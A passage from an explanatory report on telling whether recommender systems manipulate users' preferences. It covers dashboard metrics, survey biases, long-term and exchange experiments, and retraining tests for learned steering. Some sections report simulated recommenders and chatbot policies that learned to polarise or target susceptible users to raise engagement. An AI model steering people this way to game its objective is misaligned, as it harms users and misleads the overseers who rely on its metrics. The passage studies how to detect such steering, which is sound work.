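Australia is proposing a more general remedy, a legal right to opt out of algorithmic feeds. *Amusing or addictive?* (eNCA, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. Opting out may also do little for long-standing users, since people in the experiment on X mostly kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

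### Decisions by people and strategies learned by models

The Facebook documents are good evidence of what staff and executives did. Staff chose the points, recorded some of the damage and proposed changes, and executives accepted some changes and limited others. That may be enough for a court to find a company negligent. But an executive's decision to keep a harmful ranking because it raises a metric doesn't show that the ranking model learned to change users to raise that metric. The model may only have learned which posts get comments.

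The absence of such a plan from internal emails also does not show that no model learned one. Kuaishou's engineers could have built their system in good faith and seen visits rise without ever checking which habits it encouraged. None of the documents described here compares what a live recommender showed to similar new users when trained with and without credit for future visits.

The documents that become public are also not a representative sample. Companies publish papers mostly about methods that worked, although *ConAlign* notes that most changes to a mature recommender have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement. Plaintiffs quote the passages that help their case, whistleblowers copy what alarms them, and companies decide which parts of their code to release. We know more about Meta's harms than about those of many competitors partly because Meta employed people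 to study them, and a company that never asked its users how they felt would have fewer such documents to leak.

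## What manipulation would look like in routine metrics

A company already logs most of the numbers it needs to look for signs of manipulation. Engineers usually see these numbers on a dashboard as averages and totals, such as clicks per user, watch time and daily active users (the number of people who use the service on a given day). But a click counts the same whether the recommender found something the user already liked or changed what the user likes.

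In the news app described earlier, the dashboard would show a user's clicks per item rising from 0.30, when she saw only sober news, to 0.45 once outrage had changed her tastes. The outrage feed would score 0.25 by her original tastes, which is worse than sober news. But the company scores the feed by the tastes the feed created, so the change counts as a success. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general point that satisfying people's expressed preferences can't show whether the system shaped those preferences.

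Scoring by initial tastes is a useful warning, but the score would also fall for the listener who came to love jazz. Every other pattern that manipulation might produce has an innocent explanation too:

| Possible mechanism | Pattern in the metrics | Innocent explanation | Figure that helps separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed drives light users away | Average engagement rises while total engagement falls | Light users leave for other reasons | Departures among similar users with a different feed |
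| Users become easier to predict | An unchanged model becomes more accurate | New users settle into habits | Accuracy for users who joined long ago |
| Tastes converge | Users' choices overlap more | Everyone is watching the same hit | Overlap in what users search for |
| Interests shift | Users move away from their initial interests | People change anyway | Movement among similar users with a different feed |
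| The feed exploits impulses | Engagement rises while satisfaction falls | The news is grim that week | Regret about the extra minutes |
| The policy prepares users for later items | Unpopular items precede more clicks on something else | The recommender is exploring | Whether this continues once it knows the user's tastes |
| The policy targets susceptible users | A few users account for most of the gain | Enthusiasts found what they wanted | Satisfaction and regret within that group |

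### Averages that rise because people leave

Suppose a service shows one item to each of 1,000 users. Of these, 600 click 10% of the time and 400 click 30% of the time, which gives 60 + 120 = 180 clicks, or an average click rate of 18%. If half of the first group then leaves, the remaining 700 users produce 30 + 120 = 150 clicks. The average click rate rises to 21.4%, even though total clicks have fallen by a sixth and the remaining users click as often as before.

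The company can check this by looking up the click rate of the 700 remaining users before the others left. It was already 21.4%, so none of the rise comes from a change in behaviour. The company can also keep all 1,000 original users in the calculation and count those who left as making no clicks. The rate then falls from 18% to 15%. Similarly, in an A/B test, it can divide by everyone assigned to a version, including people who have stopped using the service.

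Total clicks aren't enough to detect the loss if newcomers replace the people who left. Suppose 300 new users arrive who click 30% of the time. The service has 1,000 users again, with 240 clicks and an average click rate of 24%. Every headline figure is now unchanged or higher, although half of the light clickers have gone. The loss would show up only if the figures were split by when users joined.

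These figures show that people left, but not why. Many of the light clickers might be students whose holidays have ended. If 10% of the light clickers in a group randomly assigned a different feed also left, the original feed would account for about 40 of the 50 percentage points.

### Users who become easier to predict

A recommender's predictions can become more accurate because the model has improved or, as Krueger and colleagues point out, because its users have changed. To separate the two, engineers can keep an unchanged copy of the model and test it on new data. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70% of users' responses in January. In June, the retrained model gets 78% right and the unchanged copy gets 75%. Retraining explains three of the eight extra points, so the other five must come from changes in the data. The unchanged copy's improvement would be surprising, because an old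 model should normally get worse as new items appear and tastes change.

The comparison works only if the test items are chosen at random, since a live recommender mostly shows items that it predicts people will like. The unchanged copy must also have the same amount of history for each user in both months, or it will do better in June just because it has more data. And the users must be the same people, or the departure of unpredictable users could explain the rise.

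A measure that doesn't depend on any model is entropy, which the Spotify podcast study used for the variety of people's listening:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of a viewer's choices in the first category, and so on. If she divides her choices 50%, 30% and 20% between cooking, sport and politics, H is 1.03. If the split becomes 80%, 10% and 10%, H falls to 0.64.

Entropy also limits how accurate any recommender can be. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) calculates this ceiling from the entropy and the number M of different things the user has chosen. The usual formula, in which Π is the highest possible accuracy, is:

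H = −Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) ln(M − 1)

For the viewer with three categories, the ceiling on accuracy rises from about 51% to 80%. A recommender could therefore become much more accurate without modelling her preferences any better.

This simple version of entropy ignores the order of choices. Someone who strictly alternates between sport and politics has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two categories, even though her next choice is always predictable. The paper therefore uses the Lempel-Ziv estimator, which gives a lower figure when sequences repeat.

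*Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) found that, among 1,037 readers of a real service, the average entropy of the topics they read fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 about five weeks later. The paper suggests that ranked recommendations contributed to the fall. But these readers had all joined in May, so they may have sampled widely at first and then settled on what they liked. Figures for long-standing readers in the same weeks would help to test this explanation.

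The entropy of a user's choices can also fall because the feed offers less variety, even if her tastes haven't narrowed. Her searches reflect her tastes better, although recommendations can influence searches too. A company could also occasionally show everyone a small, fixed mix of items and measure the entropy of their choices from it.

### Tastes that converge

The Jaccard index measures how similar two people's choices are. It is the number of items both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people each watch ten videos and have two in common, the index is 2/18, or 0.11. If they later have five in common, it is 5/15, or 0.33.

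In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) used this index in simulations of 100 users whose tastes never changed. They paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and compared the overlap in their choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level but soon returned to it. When they were repeatedly retrained on the users' choices, overlap grew beyond the ideal level without making the recommendations more valuable to users.

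Convergence in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that tastes have changed. It can still be a sign of poor service, since in this simulation the users who lost the most value generally converged the most. Real companies don't know what the ideal recommendations would be, so they would need to compare the overlap with that of similar users on a different feed.

An average over all pairs of users can also miss convergence within groups. Suppose the overlap between any two users' choices is 0.3 at first. The users then split into two equal camps, with an overlap of 0.5 within each camp and none between them. The average over all pairs falls to about 0.25, which looks like greater diversity, although each user's choices have become more like those of their own camp. Comparing each user with their closest neighbours, as Chaney and colleagues did, would reveal the camps.

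### Movement in interests and in the mix of users

A user's interests can be written as a list of numbers, such as her click rates for cooking, sport and politics. Cosine distance measures how far the balance between them has moved:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

We get a · b by multiplying the old and new numbers for each topic and adding the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists, each found by squaring the list's numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. If her click rates move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the distance is 1 − 0.31/(0.678 × 0.583), or about 0.22.

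If all three rates doubled, the distance would be zero because the balance between them would be the same. The measure would therefore miss the woman who watches more late at night although her tastes haven't changed. The distance can also rise when only the company's estimate of a user has changed, as happened with automated accounts in a TikTok audit. To avoid this, analysts should calculate both lists in the same way and use click rates rather than numbers of clicks. If they used numbers of clicks, showing someone twice as much politics would look like a doubling of her interest in it.

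Krueger and colleagues used cosine distance to track interests in their simulated news service. For changes in who was using the service, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each group's current share of users with its initial share:

KL = sum over groups of: current share × ln(current share / initial share)

In the example with 1,000 users, light clickers fell from 60% of users to 42.9%, and heavy clickers rose from 40% to 57.1%. The divergence is 0.429 × ln(0.429/0.6) + 0.571 × ln(0.571/0.4), or about 0.06. If every light clicker had left, it would have been 0.92. The cosine distance is zero for everyone who stayed, so the two measures together show that the mix of users changed but the interests of those who stayed didn't.

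Both figures would also change during an election or after an advertising campaign. The feed becomes a more likely cause if people mostly move towards topics that earn the recommender more engagement, and similar users with a different feed don't. This still wouldn't show that the recommender learned to move people towards those topics because doing so increases engagement.

### Engagement rises while satisfaction falls

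A recommender may exploit people's impulses without changing their interests. The warning sign is a growing gap between what people do and what they say about it afterwards. Some gap is normal. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. A rise in engagement that widens the gap deserves investigation.

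Several companies have seen early gains in engagement reverse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected examples for a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite change and ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

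*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on practice in industry, describes a similar reversal when Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. According to the report, the effect of a social media ranking change on daily active users can also take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size smoothly, a two-week test would measure only about 28% of it.

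These examples suggest that satisfaction can give an earlier warning of manipulation than retention can. They also show that engagement sometimes corrects itself, because people who dislike a service eventually use it less. But we can't rely on this if the recommender has made using the service a habit or changed what people like.

Companies can also measure how deliberate people's visits are. Someone who opens an app unprompted has made more of a choice than someone who taps a notification. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses people's return visits to content as a training signal and reports better long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. If total visits rise while unprompted visits and returns to saved items fall, the extra visits may have little value to users.

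Regret is harder to measure because it takes time to appear. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system partly by whether people, looking back, still endorse what happened. But Bob would endorse his conversion to conspiracy theories, so a company could also ask people in advance how they want to use the app. If a man says on Monday that he wants to spend 20 minutes a day on it and then spends an hour on Thursday, Thursday's feed can't have influenced his answer.

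Satisfaction might also fall because of a price rise, or because of a week of terrible news, which could increase viewing at the same time. To check, the company could ask users about different parts of a session. Bad news would probably make people less happy with the whole session. If average sessions grew from 30 to 40 minutes and people regretted mainly the last ten minutes, a better explanation would be that the recommender was exploiting their impulses.

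### Unpopular items that pay off later

A policy that changes people to get more reward later may first have to show them things they don't want. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did this when it learned to profile, polarise and then satisfy its users. In a company's logs, this would appear as a run of recommendations with low predicted response, followed by a rise in users' responses to different content.

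Engineers can measure how much predicted click rate the recommender gives up with each recommendation by subtracting the shown item's rate from the highest rate among the available items. They can then check whether users for whom it gave up more on one topic later became more responsive to another.

Recommenders also show unpromising items for good reasons, such as learning about a user or adding variety. Exploration can raise later engagement too. Luo and colleagues think this happened when a short-video app showed people celebrities and then adjusted its other recommendations. Looking at which responses rise helps distinguish exploration from manipulation. If the recommender has only found something the user already liked, her response to items whose appeal it had already learned should stay roughly the same. In the polarisation example, however, left-wing users became much more likely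 to click on left-wing articles, which the recommender had already learned they preferred.

Exploration should also become less common as the recommender gets better at predicting a user's tastes. If it keeps showing unpopular items to users whose tastes it already predicts well, exploration is a poor explanation. This is the only pattern in the table that bears directly on whether a policy learned to change users for later reward. A myopic model could still produce it, for example if engineers had added a rule that forces variety.

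Anyone who searches for this pattern will find false examples. With 50 topics, there are 2,450 ways to choose one topic that might prepare users and another that might benefit. At the usual 5% significance level, about 120 of these pairs would look significant by chance. A finding should therefore be repeated with new users before anyone takes it seriously.

### Gains that come from a few people

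Suppose 1,000 people each watch 30 minutes a day. A new ranking adds 30 minutes a day for 20 of them and changes nothing for the other 980. Average watch time rises by 2%, to 30.6 minutes, which would look like a small improvement for everybody. The median stays at 30 minutes. In the chatbot simulations described earlier, a policy learned to target the susceptible users, who also made up 2% of the total.

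Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Staff at several platforms said they often saw large differences between groups, such as frequent and occasional users, while others thought these were rare. A YouTube study that the workshop cites tried to reduce the unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

A company can find concentrated gains by comparing the whole distribution of watch time in the two groups of an A/B test. In the example, the median is the same in both groups, but the 99th percentile is 30 minutes in one and 60 in the other. Identifying the people affected is much harder, because nobody can see how long a particular user would have watched with the other ranking. Selecting the users whose viewing increased most doesn't help, since some people's viewing always increases by chance.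 Analysts need to define subgroups of users before the test, for example by whether people had previously set a limit on their screen time.

A gain concentrated in a few users can be innocent. The 20 people might be football fans who have found match highlights, in which case they should be more satisfied and no more likely to regret the time they spend. If they are also trying to use the app less, or keep telling it that they aren't interested, the gain looks much more like manipulation. But a survey that reaches only a small share of users will contain very few answers from these 20.

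### Why surveys can miss the problem

Several of these checks depend on surveys, which very few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. A company would need about 38,000 answers in each of two groups to reliably detect a fall in satisfaction from 60% to 59%, which at Kuaishou's rates would take at least 380 million views per group.

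The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. If half of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied users respond but only 1% of the dissatisfied, the company gets 15 positive answers and 5 negative ones, and would conclude that 75% are satisfied. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for non-response in Meta's surveys by weighting answers according to characteristics such as age, region and activity. This helps if, say, young people respond less often. It can't correct for satisfied people responding more often than dissatisfied people who are otherwise alike, and no weighting can recover the views of people who left before the survey.

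Kuaishou's survey also has the timing bias described earlier, because it appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video. Meta's surveys could appear after any recommended video, including ones people skipped.

Even large surveys may not detect the kinds of problems Facebook's staff reported after the change to "meaningful social interactions". According to Cunningham and colleagues, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction in a 2018 test of the change. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. According to an internal document, measures of sentiment were often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

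People's standards also adapt. A man who has spent a year with a feed of angry posts may find a calmer feed dull and give the angry posts four stars, when he would once have given them two. His satisfaction score would rise because he has changed. To detect this, a company could ask long-standing users and newcomers to rate the same set of posts every few months, though newcomers may differ in other ways. Asking can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form preferences while answering, influenced by the wording and order of the questions.

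Surveys may stop being an independent check once companies train recommenders on the answers. Meta now uses predicted survey answers to rank Facebook Reels, giving a modest boost to videos with high predictions. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Li and colleagues trained Kuaishou's recommender on survey answers, then counted an increase in satisfied answers as a success. People may have been happier in both cases, but a recommender can also improve its survey results by learning which videos leave a good impression for the few seconds in which people answer, even if they would regret the evening as a whole.

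Companies also tend to choose survey questions whose answers correlate with engagement. Li and colleagues defended their question partly by showing that satisfied users engaged more with the video. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how well the answers helped predict whether people would return the next day. Including answers about how likely people were to come back for similar posts raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Including answers about whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

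This method makes sense for choosing a question to predict retention, but it works poorly for detecting manipulation. The woman who is still watching at one in the morning might honestly say that she is very likely to return and that the video wasn't worth her time. Only the second answer would reveal the problem, and this method would discard the question that produced it.

A company that wanted an independent check could keep the answers to at least one survey question out of both training and product decisions. It would need to wait long enough for regret to appear, then ask a random sample of users, including people who had skipped the videos or stopped using the service. Getting answers would be difficult. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research news service that kept its weekly surveys as short as it could, and very few readers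 filled them in.

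## Live tests that separate changed users from better recommendations

A company may suspect from routine metrics that its recommender is changing users. To find out how much of a rise in engagement comes from those changes, it needs an experiment that goes beyond an ordinary A/B test.

Suppose users with a new ranking policy make 12.0 clicks a day and users with the old one make 10.0. After a few weeks, three differences between the groups could explain the gap: the policies, the company's records of what users clicked on, and any changes in the users themselves. Because the records differ, even identical policies would now show the two groups different things. Random assignment rules out most other explanations, but it doesn't show how much each of these three contributed to the 2.0 extra clicks.

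Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. If the gap grows from 0.8 clicks in September to 2.0 in December, the users may have changed, or the new ranking may suit December better. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report that Google's search advertising team found it practically impossible to correct for such shifts with statistical models, because changes in users were often much smaller than the immediate effect of a new version.

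### Giving both groups the same system

The team changed the experiment instead. Both groups first get the same system, which checks that the random split worked. One group then gets the new version, usually for about three months. Finally, both groups get the same system again. Any difference in this post-period must come from what the groups experienced earlier.

In the example, suppose both groups return to the old ranking and make 11.2 and 10.0 clicks a day. If the effects of the ranking and of changes in the users are additive, 1.2 of the 2.0 extra clicks came from changes in the users and 0.8 from the ranking.

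Google used the test to study whether people learn to ignore advertisements or to notice them more. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's readiness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along this curve:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

The final change differed between the ten cases, but about the same learning rate k fitted all of them. Engineers who know k can stop a test earlier and estimate the final change. If half the change happens in the first 30 days, a change of 0.6 clicks by then implies a final change of about 1.2.

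*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people became more likely to click on ads when the ads they had already seen or clicked on were relevant and led to good pages. Google gave ad quality more weight in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Extra ads could raise clicks in a short test while teaching people to ignore ads, so in this case the change in users eventually lowered the metric.

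Google tracked browser cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser, so people who deleted them dropped out of the study. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that the results were a quirk of long-lived cookies, because ad quality reliably predicted the effects, larger changes had larger effects, and comparisons that should have shown no effect showed none. The measurements describe whole groups, so they can't identify which individuals changed.

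The drawback is that the company can't tell whether its users have changed until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a second group, drawn each day from a large pool of users who normally get the old version, and gave it the new version for that day only. On any given day, both groups use the same version but differ in how much they have used it before. If the long-term group makes 12.0 clicks and the day's cohort makes 10.8, the difference is again 1.2, and the company can track it while the treatment is still running. Each person in the daily cohort also has little exposure to a version that may turn out to be harmful, although the long-term group still uses it for months.

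### Records, departures and fading effects

A personalised system can treat two groups differently even when both have the same version, because it has learned from different records. Suppose a music app starts showing lyrics for folk songs. A listener plays 20% of the pop songs it recommends, 10% of the folk songs without lyrics and 30% of the folk songs with them. If she is in the long-term group, the recommender learns that she now plays more folk than pop and offers her folk, so she plays 30% of its suggestions. For a listener with identical tastes in the daily cohort, the recommender's records come from the version without lyrics, so it offers her pop and she plays 20%. The comparison would attribute the 10-point gap to changed users, although nobody's tastes have changed.

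One remedy is to personalise recommendations for both groups using only data from before the experiment. Suppose the groups in the first example then make 10.4 and 9.9 clicks in the post-period, instead of 11.2 and 10.0. Both groups click less because old records produce worse recommendations. If we again assume that the effects add up, changes in the users account for 0.5 of the original 1.2-click gap, and differences in the records account for the other 0.7.

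Old records also become less realistic over time. Instead, the company could give each long-term user the recommendations it would choose for a similar person who had the old version, but no two people match perfectly. It could also personalise for large, fixed groups of similar people, so that one person's history barely affects her own feed. Each remedy temporarily makes some people's recommendations worse, so the company should keep the measurement short.

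Departures cause a different error. If the new ranking drives away people who click little, the two groups' average clicks will differ in the post-period even if nobody who stayed has changed. Counting those who left as making no clicks gives a better measure of the ranking's overall effect, but it doesn't isolate a change in tastes. To do that, analysts would need to compare the people who stayed with people in the other group who behaved similarly before the test.

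Changes can also fade while the company measures them. If the gap of 1.2 clicks halves every week, its average over the first week is only about 0.87. Analysts can plot the gap day by day and use the trend to estimate its initial size. But the first days may be unusual, because one group has just lost a feed it was used to while the other has noticed no change.

### Holdouts that last for years

Some changes in behaviour take longer than three months to develop. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes a holdout group at Facebook that gets none of the changes under test, which lets the company measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. Collis used the group in a nine-year study of how ads affect users' welfare, because people can take a while to adjust their behaviour. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes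 experiments that varied the density of ads to see how members' behaviour changed over time.

A long holdout measures the combined effect of better policies, fuller records and changed users. To separate them, the company could move a random half of the holdout group to the current product. If these people behaved like everyone else within days, lasting changes in users would be unlikely to explain the original gap between the holdout group and everyone else. If they took months to catch up, either they were changing or the recommender was still learning about them. Holding the recommender's records of them fixed would help to show which.

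The size of a holdout depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (smallest effect)²

If daily clicks vary between people with a standard deviation of 15, a test with 2,500 people per group would usually detect a difference of 1.2 clicks. Detecting a difference of 0.1 clicks would take 360,000 people per group.

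People in the holdout group miss any improvements for as long as the holdout lasts. This is a worse ethical problem when the improvement is a protection, such as showing fewer videos about self-harm. A company can give the holdout group these protections too, but then the holdout no longer measures their effects.

### Exchanging policies between groups

A post-period on the old system shows what remains after people lose a feature. It can miss effects that depend on having the feature, as the asymmetry between turning X's algorithm on and off suggests. To avoid the self-selection that complicated that experiment, a company could randomly assign new users to one of two rankings, then give a random half of each group the other ranking. The first example would then have four results:

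| Earlier ranking | Clicks with the new ranking now | Clicks with the old ranking now |
|---|---|---|
| New | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Old | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Here the effects do add up. Earlier exposure to the new ranking is worth 1.2 clicks in either column, and having it now is worth 0.8 in either row. The news app from earlier gives a very different table, in which the figures are the chances of clicking on the next item:

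| Earlier feed | Outrage now | Sober news now |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Sober news | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If the company showed everyone sober news in the post-period, it would find no difference and might conclude that the users hadn't changed. If it showed everyone outrage, it would find a difference of 0.20. The exchange also shows whether changing the users raised the objective. People who are new to outrage click on it less than on sober news, while people who have already seen it click on it more. The company would have to measure clicks on the first item after the exchange, because one outrage item is enough to change this user.

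The same table could result from recommending jazz to listeners who had to get used to it, so the pattern isn't proof of harm. The pattern would also appear if the recommender needed time to learn which outrage items each person liked. Making both groups' recommendations without individual users' records would test that explanation.

The company can also train a separate recommender on each group's responses, then swap the recommenders between groups. Because the groups were alike at the start, what a recommender has learned about general tastes should work equally well on the other group. If each recommender does better with its own users, even without individual records, those users have probably changed or the people it served badly have left. This single swap after training is meant to diagnose what has already happened, unlike context swapping, which exchanged groups throughout training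 to remove an incentive.

These tests need many users, because detecting that a ranking's effect depends on earlier exposure takes about four times as many as detecting a simple difference of the same size. An exchange also gives a suspect policy to people who have never had it. A cautious company would first remove the policy for some existing users. It would then try the policy on new people only if they volunteered, for a short time and with a rule for stopping early.

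### When one group affects the other

All these comparisons are unreliable if one group's treatment also affects the other group. Suppose a new ranking leads people to write angrier replies. Users with the old ranking read those replies too, so the test may show little difference even though both groups have become angrier.

A company can reduce this interference by randomising whole towns, schools or circles of friends, so that most people's contacts have the same version. But people within a cluster resemble each other, so each person adds less information. If clusters have m people and behaviour within them has a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many users. With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 11 times. Randomising regions that have their own creators could also reveal effects on what people post.

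Training one model on data from both groups in an A/B test can hide a change in users. Suppose the news app shows outrage to half its users, whose chance of clicking on it rises to 0.45, and then trains one model on everyone's clicks. Nearly all the data on outrage come from this half. If the model ignores past exposure, it will predict a chance of about 0.45 for everybody and start showing outrage to the control group too. That exposure soon raises the control group's click rate to 0.45, so the test finds no difference. It also exposes more people to a possible harm than the company planned.

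Luo and colleagues considered this problem in their study of the bedtime campaign. Responses from the boosted group could have altered the shared model, and videos that became popular in that group could have risen in other people's feeds. They argue that the effect was probably small, partly because only 10% of users were in the boosted group, the boost changed at most about one recommendation in 400 per day, and each person's feed depended mainly on their own history. They think any leakage would make their estimates too low.

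The 10% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because boosted users were about eight times as likely as everyone else to receive a reminder video and so made up nearly half of all recipients. Luo and colleagues also found that, among users who were never on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., there was no difference in use between boosted users and the rest. This confirms that the boost was confined to the right hours, but it can't rule out a change in the shared model, because such a change would have affected both groups alike.

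Interference can also make an effect look too large. If a job service moves half its applicants up recruiters' lists, those applicants may get more replies only because the other half get fewer. The test would show a gain that disappears when everyone has the new version.

To keep the groups' training data apart, the company has to split the whole feedback loop. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Krauth, Wang and Jordan, lists three steps in that loop: recommending, collecting responses and retraining. An ordinary A/B test may split only the first. The company can split all three by training a separate model for each group on only that group's responses. The groups should then be the same size, since a model trained on 1% of users could do worse than one trained on 99% simply because it has less data.

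### Measuring a platform's power to steer

These tests mostly require control of the platform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that outsiders can sometimes estimate. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by choosing a different algorithm:

P = maximum over available algorithms f of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

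Here z(u) is what a user does now, z_f(u) is what she would do under algorithm f, and E is the expected value. Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of some genre a day, and under another algorithm they would watch 15, 20 and 40. The average change is 5 minutes. If no available algorithm would produce a larger average change, P is 5. Decreases count as change too, so they don't cancel out increases.

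Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning from steering. A model's error after launch is the sum of two parts:

error on present users + (error on users as the model will make them − error on present users)

Learning reduces the first part by fitting existing data, and steering reduces the second by making people easier to predict. The paper proves that a platform with low performative power can gain little from steering, provided that small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in the error. In its theoretical market model, personalisation increases a monopolist's power, while competition and the option to go elsewhere reduce it. A platform can have high performative power without using it.

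*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated a lower bound for search engines without help from Google or Microsoft. Its browser extension, Powermeter, hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds, randomly decided whether to rearrange it, and then revealed it. Some pages had two results swapped, and others had ads or shopping boxes removed. If someone repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement.

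Over five months, 85 people made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks, but only 24% when swapped with the second. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding ads and boxes cut its clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither change. The top result got the most clicks in every order tested, but Google's own first choice got more clicks there than other results did.

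The findings bear on a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. They show that a platform can redirect behaviour just by reordering a page, but not that it changed the users themselves, because the analysis assumes that one altered page doesn't affect a person's later searches. Researchers could adapt the method to a feed by keeping each volunteer on one arrangement for months, then giving everyone the same arrangement in a post-period.

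Participants knew the study's purpose and chose to install the extension, which recorded the positions of their clicks but not their searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded the first four days of data in case knowing about the study changed how people behaved. Most A/B tests don't get this level of consent, but recruiting people individually keeps the sample small. The rearrangements must also be mild. The researchers report that a Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because quality dropped.

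### Retraining the recommender to test for learned steering

A post-period can show that users changed, and an exchange can show that the change raised the score. To find out whether a policy learned to cause the change because it raised the score, engineers have to alter the training and see whether the policy changes. For the news app with a discount factor of 0.9, they would get these results:

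| What training rewards | First item for a new user |
|---|---|
| The next click only | Sober news |
| All later clicks | Outrage |
| All later clicks, with the effect on users removed | Sober news |

The first two rows differ only in their time horizon. Comparing them is useful but not conclusive, because a longer horizon can change a policy for other reasons. For example, the policy may learn to try varied items early because it can use what it finds out later.

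The test in the third row checks the explanation more directly. In a simulator, engineers can switch off the rule by which recommendations change users. They can't do that with real people, but they can remove this effect from the training data. If the app chose some early recommendations at random, engineers could pair each one with the later clicks of a similar person who didn't get it. Across many such pairs, later clicks would no longer depend on the early recommendation, so training couldn't credit it for them.

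If the policy then stops recommending outrage to new users, it had probably learned to recommend it because doing so led to later clicks. But breaking the link removes every lasting effect, including a loss of trust after clickbait, so engineers would still need a post-period or an exchange to find out what had changed in the users. As in the narrower test for user tampering, they should compare only what the policies recommend to people whom none of the policies has influenced.

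Training runs differ by chance, so each version should be trained several times, and the difference between versions should be larger than the difference between runs of the same version. The comparison should also include the company's launch decisions, which can select for steering even if every model passes the retraining test. Hardt and colleagues count choosing a model through A/B tests as a way of optimising for the users the model will create.

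Kuaishou compared different horizons in a simulator and reported how soon simulated users returned, but not how the recommendations differed. The comparison therefore can't show what the policy learned from the longer horizon.

Retraining a large recommender many times takes a lot of computing power, and the random recommendations that make the data usable slightly worsen some people's feeds. But the comparison needn't expose anyone to a harmful policy, because engineers can give each version the same profiles of new users and compare the resulting lists without showing them to anyone.

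## Estimating and penalising preference change before deployment

Live tests detect changes in users only after they have happened. If a company could predict these changes, it could reject a harmful policy, or train it differently, before anyone used it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to predict such changes from the records companies already keep of what they showed people and what people chose.

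### Simulating users from logs

As in matrix factorisation, the method describes each item by a list of numbers x and a user's preferences by a list u. Their product u · x is the value of the item to that user. The logs contain choices but not preferences, so the method needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule connecting the two. When all the items on offer are equally common, the rule is:

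chance of choosing x is proportional to e^(β u·x)

Here β measures how consistently the user picks what she prefers. If β is 0, she picks at random.

Suppose a woman who can choose between politics and sport picks politics 60% of the time. If β is 1, politics is worth 0.41 more to her than sport. If β is 4, it is worth only 0.10 more. Her record fits both a strong preference with erratic choices (low β) and a weak preference with consistent ones (high β), so engineers have to assume a value for β. If they hold β fixed and her choices become more consistent, their estimates will show a change in her tastes even if her tastes stayed the same.

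Given a choice model, the method has four steps:

1. Engineers train a neural network on users' histories to estimate what each user's preferences will be next. The choice model turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what people really chose.
2. They take a user's history and let the new policy produce the next list of items.
3. They draw a set of preferences from the network's estimate and use the choice model to pick an item for the simulated user.
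4. They add the list and the choice to the history, then repeat from step 2.

Repeating the simulation many times shows how preferences might develop under a policy that nobody has used. But the new policy will create histories unlike those in the logs, so the network has to generalise. It is more likely to do this well if the logs come from many different policies.

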